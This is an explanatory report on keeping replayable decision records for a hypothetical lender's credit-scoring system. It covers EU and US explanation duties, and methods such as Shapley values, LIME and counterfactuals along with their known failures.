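| Times | Application received at 10:14:02 on 3 March, decided at 10:14:06 |
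| Inputs as the system saw them | Her answers, the credit report as the bureau returned it, and the figures the software calculated from them |
| Versions | Rule set 31, data-preparation code 8, default model 4.2 |
| Rule results | Eligible, no fraud flag |
| Score | 14% |
| Thresholds in force | 5% and 12%, with a link to their approval |
| Matching rule | Rule 3, decline |
| Language model | Not used |
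| Reviewer's action and time | No review |
| Notice | The letter, the reasons in it and the time the lender sent it |

The inputs are the easiest part of the record to get wrong. A lender might store only an applicant's customer number and plan to fetch her credit report again if she complains. By then the bureau will have updated the report, and the lender will be examining different facts from the ones used in the decision. The version of the data-preparation code also matters, because a change in how it calculates an input such as average monthly income can change the score even if the model stays the same.

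Recording "no review" is also better than leaving the field empty, because a blank could mean either that no officer looked at the case or that one did and the system failed to log it. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) describes a format in which every record must state whether anybody overrode the system, yes or no. For a referred applicant, the lender would also need to record the prompt, the language model's version, its summary and recommendation, and what the officer decided and when.

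With this record, an analyst can replay the decision. She loads model 4.2, feeds in the stored inputs, gets 14% again, and confirms that rule 3 declines the application. If she gets 9%, either the record is incomplete or somebody changed something. Replaying is a good test of the record and can expose tampering.

Replaying the decision shows the analyst that these inputs produce 14%, but not why, or which of them mattered most. She can investigate by changing the applicant's income, for example, and running the stored model again, but she needs separate methods to interpret the results. Solozobov draws a related distinction between replaying a decision and evaluating it. To evaluate this one, the lender would need to know whether the model suited applicants like this one and whether anyone had good reason to choose 12%. Many logs that hold enough information for a replay lack the information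 needed for an evaluation.

A faithful record can also preserve a mistake. Suppose the credit report listed a debt the applicant had already repaid, and that without it she would have scored 9% and reached a loan officer. Every replay will return 14%, because the record contains the same wrong figure the system received. Solozobov describes the same fault in fraud detection, where outdated data lower a risky transaction's score from 0.85 to 0.62. The score is then below the threshold for review, so the transaction passes and leaves no case file to question. To find such errors, the lender has to compare its inputs with the original sources or hear from the applicant.

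### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will make some of this record-keeping compulsory for high-risk systems, which include AI for assessing people's creditworthiness. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The Act does not list the fields to log for credit scoring, so a lender must work out which events to record.

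Both the system's supplier and the organisation that uses it must keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Logs deleted after six months would not be available for an applicant's complaint in the eighth month.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", *The National Law Review*, July 2026). The earlier date applies to uses such as credit scoring, and the later one to AI inside products that already have EU safety rules.

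### How much a system records by itself

Some systems produce most of a decision record during normal operation, while others need extra logging. Solozobov divides a good record into six groups of information: the context of the decision, its logic, the boundary between outcomes, indicators of quality, any override or escalation, and timing. He then rates whether each of four types of system produces each group without additional tools.

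| Type of system | Groups available without extra tools | Share | Share with half marks for partial availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule engine | 5 of 6 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Machine learning combined with rules | 3 of 6 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Machine learning with human review | 1 of 6 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Several AI agents working together | 0 of 6 | 0.00 | 0.17 |

A rule engine does well because its rules are the decision logic and its thresholds are readable. It falls short only on timing, because proving that nobody has reordered or altered the log requires separate software. With machine learning, the lender can store the model and rerun it, but the boundary between good and bad applicants is implicit in the model, and other tools can only approximate it. Agents rank last partly because they spread the evidence for one decision across several logs.

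The mixed system's second place is less obvious, since it can be more automated than a model with a human reviewer. Solozobov ranks it second because rules produce evidence of why a case was referred. When a rule sends an application to an officer, the system can log which threshold triggered the referral, whereas a reviewer who steps in at her own discretion may not record her reason. The hypothetical lender runs a mixed system, so its 12% cut-off is easy to log, but the inputs to its model take more work to record.

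This analytical paper is a preprint by one independent researcher. He drew the framework from his own earlier papers, assigned the ratings himself, and did not test them on a working system. He says that empirical validation is still to come, and that the scores describe a starting point and do not measure how well an organisation governs its decisions.

The results also depend on the scoring. His main measure gives no credit for information that a company could obtain by adding ordinary logging, which describes five of the six groups for machine learning with human review. When he gives these groups half marks, the order of the four types stays the same, but the gap between rule engines and machine learning shrinks by about half. The ranking is plausible, but the low score for machine learning mostly reflects what the system does by default, which a lender can improve.

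### How record-keeping changes the work

Solozobov's framework mostly addresses information that is missing from the record. But adding fields to the record can change the work it describes. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) use the title phrase for what happens when an organisation rearranges its work to produce records for accountability. They build on Agre's 1993 theory that people have to reorganise an activity into units a computer can register before computers can track it.

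Office attendance is one of their examples. Employers who wanted people in the office began counting how often staff tapped their entry badges. Some employees then came in, tapped and left, a practice known as "coffee badging". Amazon responded by requiring visits to last at least two hours, which meant more tracking. The records were meant to show who was working in the office, but they ended up identifying employees who had learned how to satisfy the rule.

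Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people in 21 countries to see whether something similar happens around algorithmic systems. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that finds paid research participants, and selected people who said they had worked with or managed such systems. Most had five years' experience or less. Participants answered multiple-choice questions and could add comments.

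Most participants (87%) said that their organisation already recorded information about its system automatically. Of the 100 participants, 58 agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those considered the changes positive. Some described colleagues who had become more careful with customer details or more serious about documentation. However, 23 said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping, and 47 said that their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance. One participant described people who changed large amounts of data to meet their performance targets, then changed it back after the audit.

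The survey relied on people's impressions, not actual records, and 100 volunteers from one website do not represent all organisations. The 23% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often evasion happens. The study is better evidence that evasion exists and takes recognisable forms, and that staff may treat a record as a measure of themselves even when it is meant to hold the organisation to account.

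In the lender's record, the fields that people fill in are the easiest to manipulate. A loan officer can't easily influence the model's version number or the score. Suppose, however, that the lender records how long each officer keeps a referred application open, to prove that reviews are thorough. If officers know that managers watch this figure, some will leave applications open while they do something else. The average might rise from four minutes to nine with no improvement in the reviews. Solozobov concedes that his format can't show whether a review was real or ceremonial.

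The lender can prevent some of this. If each log entry contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one, nobody can change data before an audit and restore it afterwards without leaving a trace. But the fingerprint doesn't stop an officer from picking the most convenient reason from a menu when making the entry. For that, the lender needs a second source, such as a colleague who reviews a sample of the same applications without seeing the officer's notes. It should also keep these records separate from performance targets where it can.

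Fuller records also have a drawback for applicants. Chappidi and colleagues point out that organisations may be tempted to collect everything and decide later what they need, which conflicts with the data-protection principles of recording only what a purpose requires and keeping it no longer than necessary. The declined applicant's record contains her income, debts and credit history. If the lender deletes the record after six months, it may be unable to answer a later complaint, but keeping it for six years means holding detailed financial information about someone it never lent money to.

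## What counts as an explanation, and the methods that produce one

With a complete record, the lender can reproduce the declined applicant's score of 14% at any time. The applicant and the lender's board need different explanations, however. The applicant wants to know why she got that score and what she can do about it, while the board wants to know whether anyone should rely on the model.

### Transparency, interpretability, explainability and justification

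Financial authorities have no agreed definition of explainability, as Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) found in *Managing explanations*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute. US bank regulators define it as how an AI system uses inputs to produce outputs. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, focuses more on whether the people affected can understand how the system reached its result.

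Four terms are worth keeping apart. The definitions of interpretability and explainability below come from the paper:

- Transparency is how openly an organisation discloses what it uses, such as the fact that a model takes part in the decision, who built it, what data it uses and perhaps its code.
- Interpretability is how far a person can understand the inner workings of a model. It concerns how the model arrived at 14%.
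- Explainability is how far a person can explain a model's output to someone, even if nobody can follow the inner workings. It concerns why the model gave this applicant 14%.
- Justification consists of reasons showing that the decision was right or lawful. It concerns whether the lender should have declined her.

An organisation can have one of these without the others. If the lender published every weight in its model, the model would be fully transparent, but no reader could work out from the weights why she got her score. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues similarly point out that the future behaviour and limits of language models remain hard to assess even when their weights are public. Robodebt's income averaging was easy to interpret and explain, but nobody could justify the debts it produced.

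If people can interpret a model, they can also explain it, but the reverse isn't always true. Both properties come in degrees, so a supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable may have to accept "yes, to a certain extent."

The terms "explainability" and "interpretability" are not used consistently. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that the US standards agency NIST assigns the questions the other way round: explainability covers how a system made a decision, and interpretability covers why it did and what the decision means to the user. A lender that buys a model under a contract promising "explainability" could get a technical description when it wanted reasons to give to applicants. The lender would do better to write into the contract the questions it needs the explanation to answer.

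### Who needs which explanation

The lender has at least four audiences, and each has a different job to do.

| Audience | What they have to do | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Correct a mistake, contest the decision or improve her chances | Which of her data counted against her, and what change would have altered the outcome |
| Loan officer | Decide a referred application | What drove this score, and what the model did not take into account |
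| Validator | Judge whether the model is fit for use | How the model behaves across all applicants, including unusual ones |
| Board | Approve the model's use and limits | What the model is for, where it should not be used, how it has failed and who can stop it |

The applicant and the loan officer need a local explanation, which identifies the inputs behind one output. The validator, who tests the model independently of the people who built it, needs a global explanation, which describes the model's overall behaviour. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, most supervisory requirements do not distinguish between audiences in this way.

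In a 1976 report on a law requiring lenders to give reasons for their decisions, the US Senate expected the reasons to show applicants where their credit was weak and to let them correct mistakes (quoted in a court decision on Law.co). Correcting mistakes also helps the lender, because an applicant who reads that her debts were a reason might spot an error in her credit report that replaying the decision would never reveal.

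A loan officer needs to know when to disregard a score. Suppose a referred applicant scores 9% mainly because of two missed payments, and his bank statements show that he was in hospital at the time. If the officer knows that the score is mainly due to the missed payments, she can decide how much they should count. Otherwise she may count them twice, once through the score and once when she reads his file.

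A validator needs to know how a credit model behaves across, say, 50,000 applications, so the reasons for one applicant's score are of little use to her. She checks, for example, whether estimated risk rises steadily with debt and how the model handles incomes that were rare in its training data. Board members don't need that detail, but several countries' guidelines expect them to understand a model well enough to challenge it.

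Pearl and Mackenzie, whom Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, think people take in causal stories more easily than statistics. So if the lender tells the applicant that her debt raised her risk, she may mistake a pattern among past borrowers for a finding that her debt will make her default.

### Models that people can read

The most direct way to explain a model is to choose one that people can read. The simplest such model is a scorecard. Suppose the lender replaced its default model with a scorecard on which an application needs at least 100 points to pass. An applicant gets 45 points if debt payments take less than 20% of their income, 30 if they take 20% to 35%, and 15 if they take more.

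The declined applicant earns 2,400 a month and pays 900 of it towards debts, which is 37.5% of her income, so she gets 15 points. She also gets 20 for income, 40 for her payment history and 10 for her time at her current address, for a total of 85. Anyone with the card can see that she fell 15 points short of 100, and that moving to the next debt band would have added those 15 points.

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether debt payments exceed 35% of income and then whether the applicant has missed a payment in the past year. The explanation for one applicant is her path through the tree. This works only if the tree is small. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can understand only about seven rules or nodes at once. Calvanese and colleagues tested tables with 1,500 rules, too many for anyone to take in as a whole.

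A generalised additive model is more flexible. It has the form

score = base + g₁(income) + g₂(debt payments) + g₃(missed payments) + …

where each *g* is a curve that the training program fits to past cases. An analyst can plot each curve, find the applicant's position on it and read off what that input contributed. A scorecard is a special case in which every curve is a set of steps. The weakness of the additive form is that it treats inputs separately. If a low income is especially risky for people with large debts, the analyst has to add a term for that pair, and a model with dozens of such terms is no longer easy to read.

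The lender can also constrain a complex model during training, for instance so that more debt never lowers the risk score when everything else stays the same. The training program then discards any pattern in the data that would break this rule. A validator can rely on the rule for every applicant without reading the model, and the lender will never have to tell a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with larger debts. However, the constraint doesn't make the rest of the model readable, and the assumption behind it may be wrong. Someone with no debts may have no record of repaying anything, which could be a reason for caution.

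Complex models often predict better, and the European Banking Authority has pointed to a trade-off between performance and explainability. The trade-off isn't fixed, and one study that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite proposes constraining a credit model's internal logic to improve both its predictions and its interpretability. A lender can measure the cost of using a simpler scorecard by testing it and the machine-learned model on the same past applications. If the complex model would avoid 20 more defaults in every 10,000 loans, at a loss of 4,400 each, using the scorecard costs the lender 88,000. Management can then decide whether the scorecard's readable logic is worth that much.

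International guidance for insurers suggests a compromise in which a simple model makes the decision and the insurer uses a complex one to challenge and refine it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that regulators may have to allow a less explainable model that performs better, provided the firm manages the risks.

### Shapley values

If the lender keeps its complex model, it needs a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. Banks and insurers often use Shapley values for this. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, was among the most widely used techniques in a 2024 survey of UK financial institutions by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority.

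The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the calculation in 1953 to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. Lundberg and Lee adapted it to models in 2017. Their version treats the model's inputs as the team members and the gap between this applicant's score and the average score as the winnings.

Suppose the model has only two inputs, income and debt. The average score across all applicants is 8%. To find the effect of knowing only the declined applicant's income, an analyst takes a large sample of other applications, replaces the income in each with the declined applicant's, runs the model and averages the scores. The analyst then does the same for debt.

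| Inputs set to the applicant's values | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| Income | 10% |
| Debt | 11% |
| Income and debt | 14% |

Income adds 2 percentage points if the analyst sets it first (from 8% to 10%), but 3 points if she sets it after debt (from 11% to 14%). The model treats a low income as more serious when debts are large, so the order matters. Shapley's solution is to average over every possible order. The general formula for the share of input *i* is

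φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

*n* is the number of inputs, *S* is any group of inputs that leaves out *i* (including the empty group), |S| is the size of that group, and v(S) is the average score when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. The second bracket is what *i* adds to the group. The sum covers every such group.

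With two inputs, each weight is 1/2:

- Income: ½ × (10 − 8) + ½ × (14 − 11) = 2.5 points
- Debt: ½ × (11 − 8) + ½ × (14 − 10) = 3.5 points

The two values sum to 6 points, the gap between 8% and 14%. Shapley values always add up this way, which is much of their appeal. However, the calculation grows quickly with the number of inputs. A model with 30 inputs has more than a billion groups, so software usually samples them or uses shortcuts suited to a particular type of model.

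The 3.5 points for debt are the part of the gap between the applicant's score and the average that the method attributes to her debt. Her score would not necessarily fall by 3.5 points if she paid her debts off. The average is also an odd standard for explaining why she didn't get a loan, because an applicant with the average score of 8% does not get automatic approval either.

Turning the values into percentages can make them less informative. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors gives an example in which an insurer tells a customer that driving history had a 40% impact on his premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. The customer learns which factor mattered most, but not whether it raised or lowered his premium.

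### Local surrogate models

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, approximates the complex model with a simple one near a single case. An analyst would apply it to the declined applicant as follows:

1. Make several thousand copies of her application, each with small random changes to the inputs.
2. Run the complex model on every copy and store the scores.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are most like her real application.
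4. Fit a simple model, usually a straight-line formula, to the weighted scores.
5. Read the explanation from the simple model.

The result might be that her score rises by about 0.9 points for every extra 100 in monthly debt payments and falls by about 0.4 points for every extra 100 in monthly income. These are rates of change near her application, whereas Shapley values divide the difference between her score and an average score among the inputs. The two methods can rank the same inputs differently without either being wrong.

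A simple model fitted near one case may be inaccurate for cases further away. If the applicant had no debt payments, the formula would give 14 − 9 × 0.9, or 5.9%. The analyst can check this by running the complex model on the changed application, which might give 7%.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation identifies the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the outcome. Software searches for it by altering the application and running the model again. For the declined applicant, the software might lower her monthly debt payments in steps of 100. At 800 her score is 13.2%, at 700 it is 12.4%, and at 600 it is 11%, below the 12% cut-off.

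| Monthly debt payments | Monthly income | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 (actual) | 2,400 (actual) | 14% | Decline |
| 600 | 2,400 | 11% | Refer |
| 0 | 2,400 | 7% | Refer |
| 300 | 3,600 | 4% | Approve |

At 11%, a loan officer would have reviewed her application but might still have refused the loan. A letter saying that lower debts would have led to "a different result" would be true but misleading, because she would have needed an officer's approval even with no debts. The lender should instead write that a loan officer would have reviewed her application if her monthly debt payments had been 600.

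Applicants usually find counterfactuals easier to use than lists of contributions. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think that for ordinary consumers, a sentence such as "your mortgage would have been approved if your average debt was 15% lower" may be more appropriate than technical detail. But a decision usually has several counterfactuals, and someone has to choose among them. To identify the smallest change, the lender must decide how 100 less in debt payments compares with another year at the same address. It also has to leave out changes that nobody can make, such as being ten years older, and should think hard about the last row of the table, which requires the applicant to earn 50% more.

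A lender may explain a refusal with a counterfactual, for example that the applicant would have been approved if her debts had been lower. This doesn't guarantee approval once she has reduced them, because the lender may have retrained its model or moved the cut-off by then.

The three methods vary the applicant's data but hold the lender's choices fixed, so they cannot show why the cut-off is 12%, which is a matter of justification.

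For the validator, analysts can extend these methods to the whole model. They can rank the inputs by averaging the size of each one's Shapley values over many applicants. They can also draw an individual conditional expectation plot, which has one curve per applicant showing how the score changes as a single input varies. This plot can reveal patterns that an average conceals. If more savings lower the score for half the applicants and raise it for the other half, the average curve may be flat, and a validator who saw only that curve would conclude that savings don't matter.

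All these methods can produce unstable or misleading accounts of a complex model, so a plausible explanation still needs testing.

### The right to an explanation in EU data protection law

In the EU, the applicant's right to an explanation comes from Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

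Relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. When CK tried to find out why, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score that suggested very good credit and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found in 2019 that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at the score. The enforcing authority nevertheless considered that the company had done its duty, and CK went to court again.

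The Vienna court that heard the second case appointed an expert to work out what the company should disclose. His list included CK's personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. He also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule over twelve months, so that she could check the information herself.

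The Court of Justice chose a different standard, holding that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. The complexity of the system did not excuse the company from explaining it. The Court suggested that a national court could accept an account of the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual.

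The ruling makes it harder for the person affected to check what a company tells her, since a plain-language account does not show the calculation. The Court offers some protection. People can obtain their personal data under another part of Article 15 and check that they are correct. A company that wants to withhold trade secrets must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests of both sides. National law cannot impose a general rule excluding access to trade secrets, as an Austrian provision did.

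A bare list of Shapley values would probably fail this test. The applicant would learn that debt counted for 3.5 points and income for 2.5, but not that the lender declines everyone above 12% or that no officer read her application, which are both part of the procedure. A list covering 30 inputs would also be hard to call concise. The non-binding summary in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) says that people should be able to understand which of their data a company used and how. The lender could use Shapley values to help write such an account if it put them into ordinary words and added the cut-off and a counterfactual.

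The requirement to explain the principles "actually applied" is a further difficulty for post-hoc methods. In CK's case, the information she received did not match the assessment that led to the refusal, and the Court held that the company would have to explain any difference between them. LIME describes a simple model that approximates the one the lender used. If the approximation is poor, the explanation describes principles that the lender did not apply.

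### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation when a decision significantly affects them and an organisation based it on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those for assessing creditworthiness. The organisation must explain the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. *EU AI Act Article 86*, an anonymous guide from Agent Liability EU, points out that this right extends to decisions in which a person is involved, while Article 22 of the GDPR covers only solely automated ones. The right could therefore help the lender's referred applicants as well as those it declines automatically.

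The guide gives the application date as 2 August 2026, which comes from the Act's original timetable. However, the high-risk requirements for credit scoring now start on 2 December 2027, according to the *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) by FPF, a data protection think tank. *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, states that the general application date is still 2 August 2026 and that the amendment postponed only certain obligations and categories of system.

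Article 86 could apply from either date. It covers only high-risk systems, which suggests the later date, but it belongs to the Act's chapter on monitoring and enforcement, which suggests the earlier one. The lender's lawyers should check the amended Article 113, which sets the dates. Unless they can confirm the later date, the lender would be safer treating the right as already in force.

Shapley values alone would not satisfy Article 86, because they concern the score and not the system's role in the decision. The declined applicant would need to learn that the lender's software turned the score into a refusal without human review. A referred applicant would need to learn that the model's score sent his application to an officer, that a language model recommended an outcome, and what the officer then relied on. The lender has to take this information from the decision record, because no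 method for explaining the default model can supply it.

### Adverse-action notices in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a US lender that declines an application to give its principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Under the regulation's text, as quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*, the reasons must be specific, and failure to reach a qualifying score is not a sufficient reason. The lender therefore can't just write that she scored 14% and its limit is 12%, even though that is accurate.

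The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal consumer-finance regulator, used to have three circulars on algorithms. In the first, the CFPB (2022) confirmed that lenders had to give specific reasons even if they used complex algorithms. In the second, the CFPB (2023) considered whether a lender could rely on the checklist in the bureau's sample forms when the listed reasons did not match the real ones. The third dealt with algorithmic scores in hiring and promotion.

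The bureau withdrew all three on 12 May 2025, and CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* still listed them in June 2026. Under the withdrawal notice, as quoted in Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025), the withdrawals were "not necessarily final", but the bureau was not to enforce or rely on the guidance during its review.

Lenders' duties have changed less than this suggests, because the regulation and its official commentary still apply. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, so a reason on a sample form doesn't meet this requirement unless it is the real one. The lender must also disclose a principal reason even if its connection with creditworthiness may be unclear to the applicant, and the commentary gives "age of automobile" as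 an example.

The commentary is otherwise undemanding. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The commentary also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. US law thus requires less from an explanation than the Court of Justice does, and a notice could comply without giving the applicant any idea of how much she would have to change.

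The commentary also covers decisions made in several stages. If an applicant fails an automatic rule, the lender must name the factor in that rule. If the lender refuses on the score alone, as it did for the declined applicant, the reasons must come from the factors in the score. If the score falls in a middle band and an officer then declines the application, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's review. Disclosing the key factors behind a credit bureau's own score does not satisfy the lender's duty to give specific reasons for the refusal.

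To choose the principal reasons from a scoring system, the CFPB accepts two methods, along with any other that gives substantially similar results. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who scored at or just above the pass mark. The largest shortfalls become the reasons. On the hypothetical scorecard with a pass mark of 100, the two methods might give these results:

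| Factor | Her points | Average, all applicants | Shortfall | Average, just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 38 | 18 | 25 | 5 |
| Debt payments | 15 | 30 | 15 | 27 | 12 |
| Payment history | 40 | 42 | 2 | 35 | None |
| Time at address | 10 | 15 | 5 | 14 | 4 |
| Total | 85 | 125 | 40 | 101 | 16 |

Her main problem is income when she is compared with all applicants, but debt when she is compared with those who only just passed. Both answers are acceptable under the commentary, but the second is more useful to her because it shows what separates her from applicants who narrowly succeeded.

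On a scorecard, each factor's Shapley value is exactly the applicant's points for that factor minus the average for all applicants, because points add up and the order in which the analyst considers the factors makes no difference. A lender with a scorecard can therefore use Shapley values to select its reasons. A complex model has no points to compare, and Shapley values are a natural substitute. The lender would still need evidence that they pick out substantially the same reasons as an accepted method. It could also calculate them against applicants near the cut-off instead of all applicants.

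The notice has to identify the principal reasons in words the applicant can recognise, so sending her the list of values would not be enough. The lender also has to decide how to group the inputs before it ranks them. Suppose the model has four measures of debt, with Shapley values of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 points, and one measure of income, with 2.5. Income comes first if the lender ranks each input separately, but debt becomes the main reason for the refusal if the lender adds the four debt measures together, because they total 3.5 points.

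## Where explanations of complex models fail

The lender could tell the declined applicant that her debts were the main reason for her score of 14%. It would find this reason using Shapley values, LIME or a counterfactual search, all of which run the model on altered applications and summarise the results. Such a summary can misdescribe the model, and even a correct one depends on choices by the lender that the applicant never sees.

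### Two correct answers for one score

Suppose a lender's model computes a score as 10 times an input A, which is either 0 or 1. The lender's data also include an input B, which always equals A. Half of all applicants have 1 for both inputs and half have 0, so the average score is 5. An applicant with 1 for both scores 10, and the Shapley values have to divide the 5 points above the average between A and B.

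The result depends on what score the analyst expects when she knows only that B is 1. The marginal version, used earlier for income and debt, sets B to 1 in a sample of all applications and leaves A unchanged. The model doesn't use B, so the average score stays at 5. The conditional version averages scores only for real applicants whose B is 1. They all have an A of 1 too, so their average score is 10.

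| What the analyst knows | Marginal version | Conditional version |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 5 |
| A is 1 | 10 | 10 |
| B is 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Both are 1 | 10 | 10 |

Averaging over the two possible orders gives the Shapley values:

- Marginal, A: ½ × (10 − 5) + ½ × (10 − 5) = 5 points
- Marginal, B: ½ × (5 − 5) + ½ × (10 − 10) = 0 points
- Conditional, A: ½ × (10 − 5) + ½ × (10 − 10) = 2.5 points
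- Conditional, B: ½ × (10 − 5) + ½ × (10 − 10) = 2.5 points

Both versions are legitimate because they measure different things. The marginal version measures how the score changes when one input changes and the other stays fixed. Changing B has no effect, so B gets no credit. The conditional version measures how much an input reveals about the score, and B reveals as much as A does. But the marginal version runs the model on applicants who cannot exist, with an A of 0 and a B of 1, and the conditional version gives credit to an input the model never uses.

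Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a version of this example to argue for marginal values, because they think an explanation should concern what causes the model's output. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a simple model to predict defaults on LendingClub loans and ranked each applicant's inputs by marginal and by conditional values. They then replaced up to ten inputs with their average values, in order of rank. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking, so that ranking would be more useful to someone who wants a loan. But in a simulated study of 1,000 genes, 40 of which affected the response to a drug, conditional values identified more of the 40.

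Researchers have still not settled the question. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) contrasts the argument of Janzing and colleagues with that of Aas, Jullum and Løland, who prefer conditional values for risk management. They object that marginal values can be implausibly large for closely related inputs, because the marginal method tests combinations that never occur in the data.

The choice matters most when B is a protected trait. Suppose A records whether an applicant lives in a certain district, B records whether she belongs to an ethnic minority, and the district's residents are exactly the members of that minority. A high score means a refusal. Marginal values let the lender truthfully report that ethnicity contributed nothing, while conditional values give ethnicity 2.5 points, which alerts a reader that the score differs by ethnicity. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations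 as feature importance measures* (2020) connects this use of conditional values with redlining, the practice of refusing loans to people from particular neighbourhoods.

Chen and colleagues found the same effect in real health data. They trained a model to predict deaths within five years without giving it people's body mass index. The conditional version still assigned body mass index some importance, because it correlates with inputs the model did use, such as waist size.

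However, 2.5 points is a poor measure of the problem in the lender's example, where every member of the minority scores 10 and everyone else scores 0. An auditor who compared the two groups' average scores would see the full 10-point difference without using Shapley values.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, conclude that there is usually no single true reason for a complicated model's decision. This leaves no correct answer to check an explanation against. They are right about questions such as how much a loan applicant's debt contributed to the decision, which have no answer until someone chooses a comparison. But other questions have one right answer. If the applicant asks what her score would have been with monthly debt payments of 600, the lender can run the model and tell her.

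### Explanations that misdescribe the model

Researchers can also test an explanation method on a model simple enough that the correct answer is known. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (preprint, September 2026) reports such a test on a readable model whose exact ranking of inputs by overall importance was known. It measures agreement with that ranking using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated.

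Kernel SHAP, a form of SHAP that works on any model by sampling, reached a tau of 0.72 with 25 samples and 0.87 with 500. LIME stayed at about 0.63 regardless of the number of samples, which means it put roughly 81% of all pairs of inputs in the right order. Its list of the ten most important inputs contained only about six of the true ten. These figures come from health surveys and concern rankings over a whole population, so they don't measure how often the reasons in a lender's letters are wrong. They show that a method can be wrong even about a model that anyone can read, and that more computing time doesn't always help.

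A plausible explanation is not evidence that a model is good. Bordt and colleagues trained a classifier on a standard breast cancer dataset to 96% accuracy, then trained the same classifier on random diagnoses. The SHAP explanations for the two models were hard to tell apart.

A Shapley value can also be correct and still mislead people about what to do. Suppose two lenders use models in which the number of credit accounts contributes to the risk score separately from everything else:

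| Number of accounts | Points at lender 1 | Points at lender 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Average over all applicants | 2 | 2 |

For someone with three accounts, the number of accounts has a Shapley value of 4 − 2 = 2 points at either lender. Closing one account would raise his risk score by a point at lender 1 and lower it by a point at lender 2. Both lenders could tell him that "number of credit accounts" counted against him, and he would not know whether he had too many or too few.

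Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general result of this kind. Their theorem covers any method with two properties:

- Completeness: the values add up to the gap between this output and the average output.
- Linearity: if the inputs do not interact, each input gets the value it would get on its own.

SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which explains a neural network's output by adding up how steeply it changes along a path from a baseline case to the actual one. The theorem states that someone who sees only the values can't be sure of predicting the model's behavior near a particular case better than by guessing, including whether raising an input would raise or lower the output.

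The theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that the input can vary continuously around the applicant's value and that some comparison cases lie outside that range. The second is that the lender could have used any of a rich family of models, including models that behave one way near the applicant and follow quite different straight lines further away. The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the applicant fixed and changes it elsewhere. Because SHAP compares her with an average over everyone, those distant changes can give her input any SHAP value, even though the model still treats people like her the same way.

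Neural networks of moderate size meet the second assumption, but linear models don't, and most methods describe linear models correctly. Decision trees, which many lenders use, have outputs that change in steps, so they can only approximate the lines in the proof. The credit accounts example shows that they can still cause the same confusion. A lender that has constrained its model so that more debt never lowers the risk score at least knows the direction of debt's effect on the score.

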